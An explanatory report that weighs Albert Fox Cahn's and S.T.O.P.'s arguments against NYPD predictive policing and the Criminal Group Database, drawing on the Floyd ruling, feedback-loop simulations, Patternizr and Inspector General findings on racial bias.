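# Albert Fox Cahn's critique of predictive policing and the NYPD gang database

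## Who is Albert Fox Cahn, and which police tools does he oppose?

Albert Fox Cahn is a lawyer who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York legal and advocacy group that opposes police surveillance. He and the group want to abolish police tools including predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from past records, and the New York City Police Department (NYPD) gang database, which lists people whom officers have labeled as gang members. They argue that both tools turn the racial bias of earlier policing into new suspicion. The NYPD denies that its database discriminates and says it gives investigators leads.

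### Cahn and S.T.O.P.

Cahn studied politics and philosophy at Brandeis University and law at Harvard. Before founding S.T.O.P. in about 2019, he was an associate at the corporate law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, advising large companies on technology policy, antitrust and consumer privacy. His official biography, S.T.O.P.'s *Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, credits him with more than 100 articles in newspapers and magazines. It also lists his testimony to public bodies, including to the New York City Council about the gang database on June 27, 2019. The op-eds listed on the same page are from the whole group, and some are by his colleagues.

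His first book, *Move Slow and Upgrade*, appeared in 2026, with the philosopher Evan Selinger as first author. Selinger and Cahn argue for gradual, evidence-based improvement over disruptive innovation, using examples from fields such as cryptocurrency, home security, exam proctoring and hiring. None of the chapters is about policing. Cahn's critique of police tools appears in his articles and testimony and in the group's reports.

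Cahn no longer runs S.T.O.P. In *A New Chapter For S.T.O.P. & Me*, a letter to supporters, he announced that he would step down as executive director and stay on as founder-in-residence, "stepping back from the work." Michelle Dahl, a civil rights attorney, took over in October 2025. In *Introducing our new Executive Director!*, Dahl described Cahn as somewhat more involved, still collaborating with the staff and sitting on the board.

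This affects which statements can be attributed to Cahn. He is responsible for what he wrote or testified himself. Until 2025 he also directed the people who wrote S.T.O.P.'s reports, but he did not write all of them. *Guilt by Association* (Ratto, Loshkajian and Manis, 2023) sets out the group's case against gang databases, and S.T.O.P.'s press release quoted its research director, Eleni Manis. Later statements come from S.T.O.P. under Dahl's leadership, and some come from alliances it belongs to. One of these is the G.A.N.G.S. Coalition (2025), which campaigns against the database and issued a statement in the month of the handover. That statement is evidence of S.T.O.P.'s position, but only weak evidence of Cahn's own.

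### Forecasts and lists

The Brennan Center's *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020) describes two forms of predictive policing. Place-based systems use records of past crimes to identify places and times that appear to be high-risk. The Los Angeles police, for example, used a program called PredPol to calculate "hot spots" for property crime. Person-based systems try to identify people who are likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. The best-known American example is the "heat list" that Chicago police began piloting in 2012, which listed the people they considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot. A court fight later revealed that the list included everyone police had arrested or fingerprinted in the city since 2013. Chicago shelved the list in January 2020.

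The NYPD's forecasting is place-based. After testing software from three firms, the department built its own algorithms and began using them in 2013 to help assign officers to particular areas. It makes separate forecasts for shootings, burglaries, robberies and several other crimes. The department says the algorithms use crime complaints, shooting incidents and 911 calls about gunfire, but not arrests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that sued the NYPD for its records, pointed out in 2020 that the department had not released the data sets needed to check this.

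A gang database, by contrast, needs no algorithm to score people. Officers decide that a person belongs to a gang and add the name to a list. The NYPD calls its version the Criminal Group Database, and the fullest outside account of it is the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD’s Criminal Group Database* (2023). The department's Inspector General for the NYPD, which reviews the police from outside the force, found 16,141 people in the database as of December 2022. Any uniformed officer who looked up one of them in the NYPD's general search system would see the gang's name beside the person's.

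Under the current rules, set out in the NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), an officer from one of a few specialized units recommends a person for entry, with a written explanation and supporting documents. The officer's supervisor reviews the file, which then goes to a team that analyzes social media, whose supervisor must also agree. Staff enter the information by hand, and the rules prohibit automatic entry. The NYPD deleted a sentence from its draft policy stating that the database uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning, saying that those terms lack standard definitions. The deletion leaves some doubt about the software used with the list, but it is not evidence that a program chooses the names.

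Cahn's side treats predictive policing and the gang database as one problem because in both cases the department uses information it already holds to direct suspicion at people whom nobody has accused of a particular crime. With a forecast, suspicion falls on whoever happens to be on the block. With the database, it falls on named individuals, partly because of whom they know.

The police also connect the gang database with prediction. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that Commissioner Jessica Tisch praises the database for its value in predicting crime, and NYPD policy lists "resource allocation" among the database's uses. In the same article, Michael Sisitzky of the New York Civil Liberties Union objected that much of the data behind police deployments comes from past enforcement, which the NYPD had concentrated in low-income communities of color.

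Still, evidence of bias in one tool is not automatically evidence of bias in the other. A map of likely burglaries contains no names and, if the NYPD's description is right, rests largely on reports from the public, while the gang database consists of officers' own judgments about individuals.

### Stop-and-frisk and the Floyd ruling

Cahn's critique draws heavily on an older practice, stop and frisk. Under American constitutional law, an officer may briefly detain a person on "reasonable suspicion," meaning specific facts that point to a crime, even when those facts would not justify an arrest. The officer may then pat the person down for weapons if the officer reasonably suspects that the person is armed and dangerous. The NYPD recorded 314,000 stops in 2004 and 686,000 in 2011.

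David Floyd and other Black and Hispanic New Yorkers sued the city in 2008. Judge Shira Scheindlin heard the case without a jury over nine weeks and ruled on August 12, 2013. Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd v. City of New York*, held the city liable for unreasonable stops under the Fourth Amendment and for racial discrimination under the Fourteenth. The case covered 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and neither side disputed these figures:

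| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of city residents (2010) | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Stops in which police seized a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops in which police seized other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

According to Ratto and colleagues, Black and Latino people accounted for 84% of stops but 52% of residents. The court's rounded numbers add up to nearly the same share, 83%.

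A gap of that size does not prove discrimination by itself, since police might make more stops where there is more crime. The city's experts argued that the people stopped should be compared with crime suspects, about 83% of whom were Black or Hispanic. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because nearly nine in ten stops ended without an arrest or a summons, and there was no reason to assume that the people in those stops would resemble the city's criminals. She preferred the method of Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor who testified for the plaintiffs and took account of both local population and local crime. He found that an area's racial composition predicted the number of stops even after accounting for its crime rate. Officers also found weapons and contraband less often when they stopped Black and Hispanic people, which suggests that they stopped them on weaker grounds.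 A similar dispute over the proper comparison applies to the gang database, whose racial make-up the NYPD attributes to the make-up of gangs.

S.T.O.P. is less careful with another of the court's figures. Police took no further action after 88% of the stops, and Ratto and colleagues write that the people involved "were stopped wrongly." Scheindlin did conclude that the officer's suspicion "turned out to be misplaced" in at least 88% of stops. But a stop based on reasonable suspicion is lawful even if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken. The 88% figure is damning, but it measures how often police found nothing to act on, not how many stops were illegal. Scheindlin's minimum for stops without reasonable suspicion was 200,000, and she thought the true number was likely far higher.

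Scheindlin ordered changes to the department's policies and an independent monitor to oversee them. She did not abolish stop-and-frisk, and the plaintiffs had not asked her to.

### Did the gang database replace the stops?

S.T.O.P. maintains that the NYPD continued stop and frisk by other means. In 2019, Blum, an intern at the group, called the database "a new age of stop and frisk" in *The NYPD's Gang Database* and wrote that it expanded after the court decision. Ratto and colleagues go further, writing that the NYPD stepped up its tracking of supposed gang members "in direct response" to the courts. A critic quoted in The Daily Beast's *‘Red Flags’ as New Documents Point to Blind Spots of NYPD* made a similar charge about forecasting software, accusing the department of "digitizing the legacy of stop-and-frisk."

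The dates do not fit the stronger version of the claim, because Police Commissioner Ray Kelly announced Operation Crew Cut on October 2, 2012, ten months before the Floyd ruling. *Kelly to Target Street Gangs That Boast on Social Media* (Rivoli, 2012) reported that the plan was to double the number of gang detectives from 150 to 300. In his speech, published by ABC7 New York, Kelly described the targets as loosely affiliated crews of young teenagers, whom he blamed for much of the violence in and around public housing. These crews had little in common with established gangs such as the Bloods and Crips. According to CBS News' *NYPD's Gang Unit Doubling In Size To Combat Violent Crime*, their rivalries did not come from drug trafficking or any other business. That helps explain why friendships and neighborhoods came to matter so much in gang policing, since a crew without ranks or a trade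 has few other visible signs.

The database's timing is less clear. The Inspector General says it was introduced in 2013, but does not give a month, and dates the procedures for adding and removing people to 2014. Scheindlin had already decided in February 2013 that plaintiffs in a related stop-and-frisk case deserved preliminary relief. So the NYPD may have launched the database, and probably wrote its rules, after rulings against the department. But it cannot have doubled its gang unit in response to the decision, which came later.

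Trujillo and Vitale (2019) make a more careful version of the argument in *Gang Takedowns in the De Blasio Era*, a report from Brooklyn College's Policing and Social Justice Project. They date the new focus on youth crews to 2012, when political and legal challenges to street stops were growing. It appeared to them that the NYPD was replacing one way of managing young people of color with another. The pressure was real, since the Floyd suit was already four years old, but timing alone cannot establish a motive, and the department offers a different one. Dermot Shea, then chief of detectives, told the City Council in 2018 that the database was a response to gangs splintering into small, violent crews, and denied that it continued stop-and-frisk.

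Growth in the database after 2013 would strengthen S.T.O.P.'s case, but the numbers conflict. Blum cites an estimate of 42,334 people, which civil rights lawyers had extracted from the NYPD. The department disputed that estimate and put the number at 17,411. Shea testified that the NYPD had already cut the list by about half from an initial 34,000.

A stop holds a person in the street, but someone can be in the gang database for years without knowing it. Under NYPD policy, an entry is "not proof of criminal behavior" and does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest. In both practices, police overwhelmingly single out Black and Latino New Yorkers and need to know little about any crime before doing so.

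### The three claims

The critique comes down to three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**The tools encode bias.** Police records reflect where officers went and what they chose to write down, as well as where crime occurred. If officers concentrated on Black and Latino neighborhoods, a forecast or list based on those records will have the same bias.

The tools amplify bias. A forecast or gang label brings more police attention to a place or person, and officers then record whatever they find there. The claim is that this feedback loop makes bias grow over time, though a tool could be biased without it.

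**Audits cannot repair gang databases.** An audit checks a system's data, rules and use from outside but leaves the system in place. Ratto and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous safeguards would not prevent the full range of harms from gang databases. In April 2023, the Inspector General published a list of faults and 17 recommendations for fixing them. S.T.O.P. (2023) welcomed the findings and renewed its call for a ban.

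## How can biased police records bias a prediction?

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that heavily patrolled places are overrepresented in police data, and that forecasting software will learn this pattern along with any real patterns in crime. Cahn has made a version of this argument. The further claim that each forecast distorts the records used for the next one comes from researchers who modeled the process.

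### What Cahn has said

Cahn explained this problem most clearly in April 2019, when he and Liz O'Sullivan, then S.T.O.P.'s resident technologist, testified to the City Council's technology committee. Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) argued that even a "fair" algorithm will discriminate if a city applies it to discriminatory data, and they gave predictive policing as the example in a footnote. Communities of color face more policing and more arrests, including false arrests, so forecasts based on past crime data are skewed against them. Cahn and O'Sullivan wanted the city to find and remedy such biases before using the data.

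That November, Cahn claimed in a solo Fast Company article, *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, that badly designed systems had encouraged "racist over-policing of communities of color." Two months later, Cahn (2020) told the same council committee that police algorithms can "recreate the worst elements of human bias."

Only the testimony with O'Sullivan traces the bias to past police records. The article attributes it to bad design, and the 2020 testimony does not give a cause. None of the three offers data about an NYPD forecast or describes a cycle in which a forecast shapes new police records. Researchers had published the main work on that cycle by 2017, before Cahn founded S.T.O.P.

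### A worked example

Suppose that two districts have exactly the same amount of crime. Police records show 60 past crimes in the first and 40 in the second, because officers used to patrol the first more heavily. The department has 100 patrols a day, and each finds 0.1 crimes on average wherever it goes. What happens next depends on how the department uses its records:

| | Police split patrols in proportion to records | Police send every patrol to the district with more records |
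|---|---|---|
| Patrols per day | 60 and 40 | 100 and 0 |
| Crimes found per day | 6 and 4 | 10 and 0 |
| Records after ten days | 120 and 80 | 160 and 40 |
| First district's share of records | 60% | 80% |

If patrols are split proportionally between the districts, the old bias persists indefinitely, and each day's recorded crimes seem to confirm it. If all the patrols go to one district, the bias grows because no officer is in the second district to record the crime that continues there.

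Under the proportional split, the department could discover its mistake by dividing each district's finds by its patrols. Six finds from 60 patrols and four from 40 both come to 0.1 per patrol, so the districts must have equal crime. The department can't calculate this rate for a district that gets no patrols. To make the correction, a department therefore has to log where its patrols go and keep sending some to every district.

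### The Oakland simulations

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known demonstration, *To Predict and Serve?*, in 2016. They simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to find drug crime. Each recorded crime raises PredPol's predicted rate for the area, somewhat as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect then fades. The program uses no information about race. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's historical police records and compared the results with an estimate of where drug use actually occurred, based on public health data and a synthetic population.

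They found that the program would have targeted Black neighborhoods at roughly twice the rate of white ones. When they added the crimes that the extra patrols discovered, the predictions moved further from the estimated drug use and kept sending police to the same neighborhoods. However, drug use is close to a worst case for this kind of software. It rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look.

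*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of red and black balls as a mathematical model of predictive policing. The balls stand for police records, with one color for each of two districts. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball decides which district an officer visits. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The district with more records therefore tends to get more visits.

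If the districts have equal crime, this procedure never reveals it. The long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution, a probability curve that here depends only on the starting number of balls of each color. Starting with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share will probably settle between 50% and 70%.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets virtually all the visits. If n is a district's number of records and λ is its crime rate, the first district's expected share of new records is n₁λ₁ / (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂), whereas its share of crime is λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). Because of the extra n, a district with more crime gains records both from its higher rate and from the visits that its existing records attract. If the two districts start with equal visits,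 the 11% district accounts for 52% of the crimes found, which is its correct share. But once it receives 52% of the visits, it accounts for 55% of the crimes found, and the gap keeps widening.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it came to receive all of them. The same happened when they compared it with a randomly chosen area that had only seven recorded incidents but nearly two-thirds of the top area's estimated drug use.

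The researchers propose discounting the crimes police discover in a district according to how often police go there. If police go to one district 90% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the worked example, this means keeping 40% of the six crimes discovered in the first district and 60% of the four discovered in the second, which leaves 2.4 in each. With this change, the urn model settled on the correct shares. The researchers also filtered the data going into PredPol, without altering the program, and its predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio.

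This result weakens part of Cahn's case. The runaway loop comes from treating the crimes police discover as a representative sample of all crime, and in principle a department can correct for that without giving up forecasting.

### Records that patrol data cannot correct

The correction assumes that officers who visit a district find crime there at its true rate. That assumption looks doubtful in the 13 jurisdictions that Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) found had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful or biased practices. They called the records from such policing "dirty data." The misconduct they cite includes that of Baltimore's Gun Trace Task Force, whose officers robbed residents. The city's chief prosecutor said the group's corruption had affected 1,700 cases.

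Dividing the number of crimes found by the number of patrols cannot remove crimes that officers invented. It also cannot correct for officers who treat people differently once they arrive, as NYPD officers did when they stopped Black and Hispanic New Yorkers on weaker grounds. The overlap between police misconduct and forecasting in 13 places is evidence of a risk, but it does not measure how much the bad records changed any particular forecast.

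### Do reports from victims break the loop?

Defenders of forecasting reply that much of the data comes from the public. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so earlier forecasts have little effect on whether the call is made.

In the worked example, suppose residents of each district also report ten crimes a day. If police split their patrols in proportion to the records, the first district's share of the records falls from 60% to 54% in ten days and continues toward the correct 50%. If police send every patrol to the district with the most records, the first district's share still rises, but it levels off at two-thirds instead of approaching 100%.

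Ensign and colleagues likewise found that public reports weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. For their two busiest Oakland areas, their formula gives the top area a long-run share of about 60% when reports and police discoveries count equally. The correct share is 56.7%, and discoveries alone produced 100%.

The main field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police tested PredPol's method in randomized experiments. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests made with and without the algorithm's forecasts and found no significant difference in the proportions of arrests by racial or ethnic group. According to Georgetown Public Policy Review's *The Perils of Predictive Policing* (2021), they also argued that a feedback loop was less likely because the Los Angeles data focused on crimes that the public had reported.

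The trial is good evidence against the claim that such software always makes arrests more biased. It doesn't show that the arrests were unbiased, because it compared the software with the department's ordinary policing. If both methods sent officers to the same overpoliced neighborhoods, the racial make-up of arrests would be similar under each. The researchers also had ties to the software, since Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the 2015 paper that set out PredPol's method.

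Another weakness of the defense based on public reports is that people do not report every crime. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Justice Department estimate that police hear about less than half of violent crimes and an even smaller share of household property crimes. This can bias comparisons between districts if reporting rates differ between them. Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting rates vary by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might fail as a result.

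Suppose the two districts still have equal crime, but residents report 12 crimes a day in the first and eight in the second. If police split patrols in proportion to records, the first district's share of patrols would stay at 60%. Even if the old records had been equal, its share would climb to 60% over time. But this kind of bias does not necessarily work against the communities Cahn has in mind. Where people distrust the police and call them less often, a forecast would lead police to send too few patrols rather than too many.

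Actual forecasts have been spread very unevenly across neighborhoods. For *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), published by The Markup, reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions found on an unsecured server. Neighborhoods where the software suggested few patrols tended to be whiter and more middle- to upper-income, and many went years without a single prediction. This pattern fits Cahn's argument, but it would also appear if poorer neighborhoods had more crime. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from police records, such as the health data that Lum and Isaac used.

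### Patternizr

The NYPD has published far more about another tool, Patternizr, which it began using in December 2016. Patternizr searches for crimes that the same person may have committed. It does not forecast where crime will happen, but its developers consider it predictive policing in a broad sense.

*A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (Chohlas-Wood and Levine, 2019) describes a program that compares crime reports in the NYPD's files. An analyst chooses one report, and the program scores its similarity to the others based on the distance and time between the crimes, the method, the suspects' height and weight, and the wording of the reports. The analyst then reviews a list that starts with the closest matches.

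In one case, an analyst looked up a robbery in which someone stealing power drills had stabbed a store employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr found a robbery in a distant precinct that also involved a drill and a needle, and the investigation led to an arrest and a guilty plea.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine built separate models for burglary, robbery and grand larceny, the theft of more valuable property. They trained the models mainly on patterns that investigators had identified between 2006 and 2015. The models completely rebuilt between 26% and 37% of the patterns held back for testing, depending on the type of crime. For about four-fifths of the test patterns, they placed at least one correct match in the top ten. By mid-2018, staff were running about 400 complaints a week through the program.

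To limit racial bias, the developers withheld suspects' race and gender from the models. They also gave map position only as boxes more than nine miles across, so it could not easily stand in for race. The models still received a measure of how common recorded crime was at each location.

The developers then tested Patternizr on between 5 and 10 million random pairs of complaints for each type of crime. No racial group appeared among the suspects in pairs scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a higher rate than in random pairs.

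The test can detect bias that Patternizr adds, but not bias already in the police files, because the random pairs come from those same files. If Black suspects are over-represented in the files, they will be over-represented in the benchmark too. The New York Civil Liberties Union complained that it had not been able to review the program before its launch and called for an independent audit, according to TechTarget's *NYPD's Patternizr crime analysis tool raises AI bias concerns*.

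Chohlas-Wood and Levine consider human review the most important safeguard, because several experts must approve a pattern before it becomes official. Automation bias could weaken this safeguard. Cahn and O'Sullivan warned in their testimony that people tend to confirm an algorithm's prediction instead of questioning it.

Even so, Patternizr is a weak example of the feedback loop because it starts with crimes already on file and does not direct patrols. A loop could develop if the NYPD retrained the program on patterns it had helped analysts find, since links it failed to suggest would be less likely to enter the new training data. That problem would be narrower than the one in the Oakland simulations.

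### How much of this applies to New York?

A runaway feedback loop can develop only if police discoveries feed the forecast, the forecast directs patrols, and the department doesn't correct the data. The NYPD says its area forecasts leave out arrests, which casts doubt on the first condition. The forecasts also cover crimes such as burglary and robbery, which people are much more likely to report to police than drug use. If the NYPD's account is right, the Oakland simulations are a poor guide to New York, and uneven reporting by the public is a likelier source of bias than patrols.

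Outsiders have had little chance to check these systems. Cahn ran into this problem on a city task force on automated decision systems, where he stood in for his boss at a Muslim civil rights organization. He wrote in Fast Company that the city had performance data and other details for dozens of its systems but refused to give them to the task force.

The NYPD may no longer use the area forecasts it introduced in 2013. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) counts three NYPD tools among the 86 that city agencies reported for 2025. Chohlas-Wood (2026) notes in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* that the city's inventory includes facial recognition and ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system. If Patternizr is the third tool, the department has either dropped its area forecasts or not reported them.

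The inventory can also be incomplete because the city relies on agencies to disclose their own AI tools, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported in September. Chohlas-Wood, a former NYPD director of analytics, points out that the list omits the department's license plate readers and its trial of AI software for reviewing body-camera footage. He also reports that the department's official position as of March 2025 was that it had not permanently adopted any new AI system since Patternizr.

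In its policy *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), the NYPD describes the tools as search software and denies that they affect any protected group disproportionately. It cites safeguards, including human involvement at every stage, but gives no test results, so the policy does not settle the question. The department names products from Domino Data Labs and IBM but withholds the names of others, saying that disclosure would interfere with active investigations. The policy mentions neither Patternizr nor area forecasts.

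In New York, the feedback loop is a plausible risk that nobody has demonstrated. There is a stronger case that NYPD forecasts inherit some bias, given the department's history, but this is also an inference. To test either claim, researchers would need the forecasts, a log of where patrols went and a measure of crime that does not depend on the police.

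## Is the NYPD gang database racially biased?

Outsiders know far more about the gang database than about the NYPD's forecasts, because the Inspector General spent more than four years investigating it. Almost everyone in the database is Black or Latino, and for years officers could add people on weak evidence. That is good reason to suspect bias, but nobody has published the data needed to work out how much of the racial gap bias explains.

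### How officers add a person

Until October 2023, the most common ground for entry was "self-admission." The New York City Department of Investigation found that officers had cited it 10,326 times for the 16,141 people on the list. Self-admission included posts on a person's own social media account as well as statements to officers. NYPD policy required posts in which membership was "clearly articulated," but officers sometimes treated certain emojis, or a photograph with known gang members, as an admission. Three Black New Yorkers are suing the city over the database, and their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Rice, Davis and McAllister, 2026) quotes Dermot Shea, then chief of detectives, on whether people say yes when officers ask if they are in a gang: "that is not generally what happens."

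Officers could also add someone to the database if they had a "reasonable belief" that the person belonged to a gang and two "independent and reliable sources" agreed. These sources could be other police officers, school safety agents or jail staff. The Inspector General examined a sample of 494 entries from 2018 to 2022, and 136 of them relied at least partly on this rule. Officers named only one source in 27 of those 136 entries and none in another ten.

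Otherwise, an officer needed two items from a list:

- frequent presence at a known gang location
- possession of gang-related documents
- association with known members
- social media posts with known members and gang paraphernalia
- scars or tattoos linked to a gang
- frequent use of a gang's colors and hand signs

The entry form treated colors and hand signs as separate items and added a box for "other."

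A teenager could meet two of these conditions, location and association, without committing a crime if he lives in a housing project that police consider a gang location and is Facebook friends with a neighbor already on the list. If he is added, his other friends will also have an associate on the list. The Inspector General found each of these elements in real files. Officers had designated entire public housing developments as gang locations, and for two minors the "known gang location" was the development where they lived. Officers had also accepted a Facebook friendship as proof of association, and an NYPD representative said that a "Happy Birthday" message could be enough.

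Ratto and colleagues give the example of a resident who wears gang colors. Shea conceded in 2018 that wearing red at a corner store known as a gang location could be enough to add someone to the database. But officers seldom cited colors, while they cited location for about 40% of the people in the database. The two-item list was the only basis for including 1,933 people, or 12%.

Blum wrote in 2019 that no one checks the NYPD's judgment about which sources are reliable. Within the department, supervisors did have to approve each entry, and a single detective and that detective's supervisor made the final decision. But in about a tenth of the sample, one person had filled more than one of the approving roles. The Inspector General also looked at 19 entries for children aged 13 or 14, and in seven of them the officer who nominated the child had also signed as the supervisor.

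### The current rules

The NYPD dropped the two-item list in October 2023. Under the NYPD's February 2026 policy, an entry requires either a self-admission or two sources, neither of whom can be the nominating officer. If the person is under 18, the officer must tell a parent or guardian within 60 days unless doing so would interfere with an investigation.

Social media posts still count as admissions, and the policy does not define what a post must contain. Rice, Davis and McAllister argue that this effectively preserves the old list, since the entry form introduced in 2023 still accepts symbols, pictures and colors as admissions. One of these can be enough to add someone to the database, whereas the old list required two items.

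They also allege that the department refused to audit its existing entries after changing the rules. Scheduled reviews should have reached all the older entries by now, but those reviews depend on arrests, parole and custody, and don't require anyone to check whether the original evidence was sound.

### Who is on the list?

The conflicting totals from 2018, 42,334 and 17,411, probably count different things. Rice, Davis and McAllister cite NYPD records of 44,940 additions between 2001 and 2018, some of them apparently to earlier databases. The department's lower figure covers only "active" members, though the NYPD also keeps the names of people it has made inactive.

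That does not fully reconcile the numbers. In 2025 the department had 13,212 active and 14,116 inactive entries, about 27,300 in all, even though it had told the Inspector General that it never permanently removes anyone. The plaintiffs allege that it purged tens of thousands of names in the three months before a council hearing in June 2018.

The active list has since shrunk by about half, based on the latest count in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025).

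| | Active entries | Black or Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 17,411 | 99% |
| December 2022 | 16,141 | 99% |
| February 2025 | 13,212 | 99% |
| October 2025 | 8,563 | Largely unchanged |

Ratto and colleagues correctly report that 98% of the people listed in the 2023 investigation were male. They also write that more than three-quarters were in their mid-twenties or younger, but that figure refers to their ages when officers added them. Some had been on the list for years by the time of the investigation. About 10% were minors when they were added, and the youngest person still active was 13 when added.

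### Does the racial gap prove bias?

Black and Hispanic people made up 99% of the database in 2022 but 49% of the city's population. As in the Floyd case, the gap alone does not prove bias, because rates of gang membership may differ between racial groups.

The NYPD says that the database covers violent street gangs, and that most perpetrators and victims of violent street crime are Black or Hispanic. Assistant Chief James Essig told the City Council in 2019 that the department "does not control the recruitments for criminal groups." Shea had testified a year earlier that police had arrested 90% of the people listed for at least one felony and half for at least one robbery.

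These numbers count against S.T.O.P.'s description of people "under no individual suspicion" of any crime. But they cover arrests, not convictions, and do not separate arrests made before a listing from those made after it. Roughly 1,700 people had no felony arrest, and the numbers do not show how many of the others were connected to a shooting.

Even the racial make-up of people who commit shootings might not explain the whole gap. If 95% of them in New York are Black or Hispanic, a list of 16,141 people with the same make-up would include about 800 people from other groups, but the database had 191. Part of the shortfall could have a cause other than bias, because people outside gangs also commit shootings and their racial make-up may differ from that of gang members.

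Part of the racial disparity also comes from the department's choice of which groups to include. According to Rice, Davis and McAllister, Shea testified that the database leaves out Russian and Albanian organized crime. An NYPD official later said the department handles such cases with federal agencies because the crimes cross boundaries. The plaintiffs also say the database has never included the Proud Boys, a far-right group whose members have committed violent felonies in the city.

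The department gives a non-racial reason for treating organized crime separately, but the choice affects the list's racial make-up. The effect is probably modest, since adding 500 white gangsters to the 2022 list would have lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 99% to 96%.

The training materials are more direct evidence of bias. Blum noted that one leaked presentation gave six examples of traditional New York gangs, all associated with people of color, and that 12 of its 13 pictures of gang members showed people of color. The slides reproduced in the lawsuit present "Mexican Tattoos" and the Puerto Rican Day Parade as signs of gang affiliation. One slide includes the question of whether Serena Williams is a gang member because of a dance she did at the 2012 Olympics, and another includes the same question about two Black basketball players holding up three fingers, a common way to celebrate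 a three-point shot. An officer who followed such training would treat ordinary Black and Latino culture as a sign of gang membership, although the slides don't show how many database entries resulted.

The Inspector General's figures provide one rough test of whether officers accepted weaker evidence against some groups. Officers used the two-item list alone for 12.3% of the Black people in the database, 11.4% of the Hispanic people and 8.7% of the white people. The differences are small, and the 8.7% represents only nine people.

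This test also misses people who met the criteria but were never entered. NYPD officials told the council in 2018 that they do not enter everyone who fits. If officers overlook white teenagers who pose with their friends and make hand signs, the bias will not appear in the files of the people they list. To detect it, researchers would need the rejected nominations, broken down by race, and a sample of similar social media posts by people of different races. Reviewers could then judge the evidence without knowing anyone's race or neighborhood.

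### Can a listing sustain itself?

A gang label could create a feedback loop. Officers who see it in their search results may stop the person more often, and those stops may give the department grounds to keep the person in the database. The old review process made it easy to keep people in this way. More than 90% of the renewals that the Inspector General examined rested on some kind of police contact. One child stayed in the database because police had marked the child as a potential witness. A single detective made the renewal decisions and typically had 400 to 450 entries to review each day.

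Devone Rice and Tyzjay Davis allege that officers stop them as often as once a month, frequently for offenses such as jaywalking and littering that police tend to ignore in other people. Their account comes from the complaint, and no court has confirmed it. Frequent stops could make a person more likely to have an arrest that counts against him at the next review. If 2% of stops led to such an arrest, a man whom police stopped every month would have a 52% chance of at least one in three years, compared with 6% for a man who behaved the same way but whom they stopped once a year.

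The current rules should weaken this loop. At each review, the NYPD must remove a person unless one of these conditions applies:

- police have arrested the person for a violent crime, weapon possession or a crime that furthered the gang's activities
- the person is on parole or probation
- the person is in custody

Sealed arrests do not count, but the policy sets no limit on how old an arrest can be.

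The NYPD's Michael Gerber testified in February 2025 that the department had added 682 people to the database since 2023 and removed 3,192, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent changes and improvements to the criminal group database policies* (2025). A feedback loop could still keep some people in the database even as it shrinks.

Researchers could test whether being listed leads to more police stops, searches and arrests by comparing the same people before and after listing, with similar unlisted people as a control group. They could also study the recent removals. If the label itself attracts stops, people should be stopped less often once the gang's name no longer appears in officers' search results. Davis alleges that police kept stopping him after the NYPD marked him inactive. If so, officers may be relying on their own memories or on other files, and removing a name from the database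 would not be enough to end the scrutiny.

### Can people find out that they are listed?

In 2023 the NYPD did not tell people they were in the gang database or let them appeal. People could request their records under the state's Freedom of Information Law, but the department almost always refused.

Ratto and colleagues misstate the figures for these refusals. They write that the NYPD rejected all 423 requests filed by the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, and 98% of requests in the past year. According to the Inspector General, the 423 were appeals against earlier refusals, and the NYPD had denied all of them by August 2022. The 98% refers to about 550 original requests since 2018.

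S.T.O.P.'s claim in September 2023 that the NYPD "refuses to budge" was also out of date. The department had granted its first appeal in October 2022 and told the Inspector General that it would generally disclose people's status from then on. The claim that the database had "no mechanism for removal at all" was inaccurate too. The NYPD could remove people at scheduled reviews, but a listed person had no formal way to request a review.

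### Charging, bail and immigration

The Inspector General found no evidence that being in the database had harmed anyone. S.T.O.P. condemned this finding, and its legal fellow Nina Loshkajian called it "preposterous" to suggest that the database might be harmless. The finding is weak evidence that the database is harmless, because the investigators did not follow listed people over time, and most of them could not have known to complain. But S.T.O.P. has also had trouble tracing particular harms to the database.

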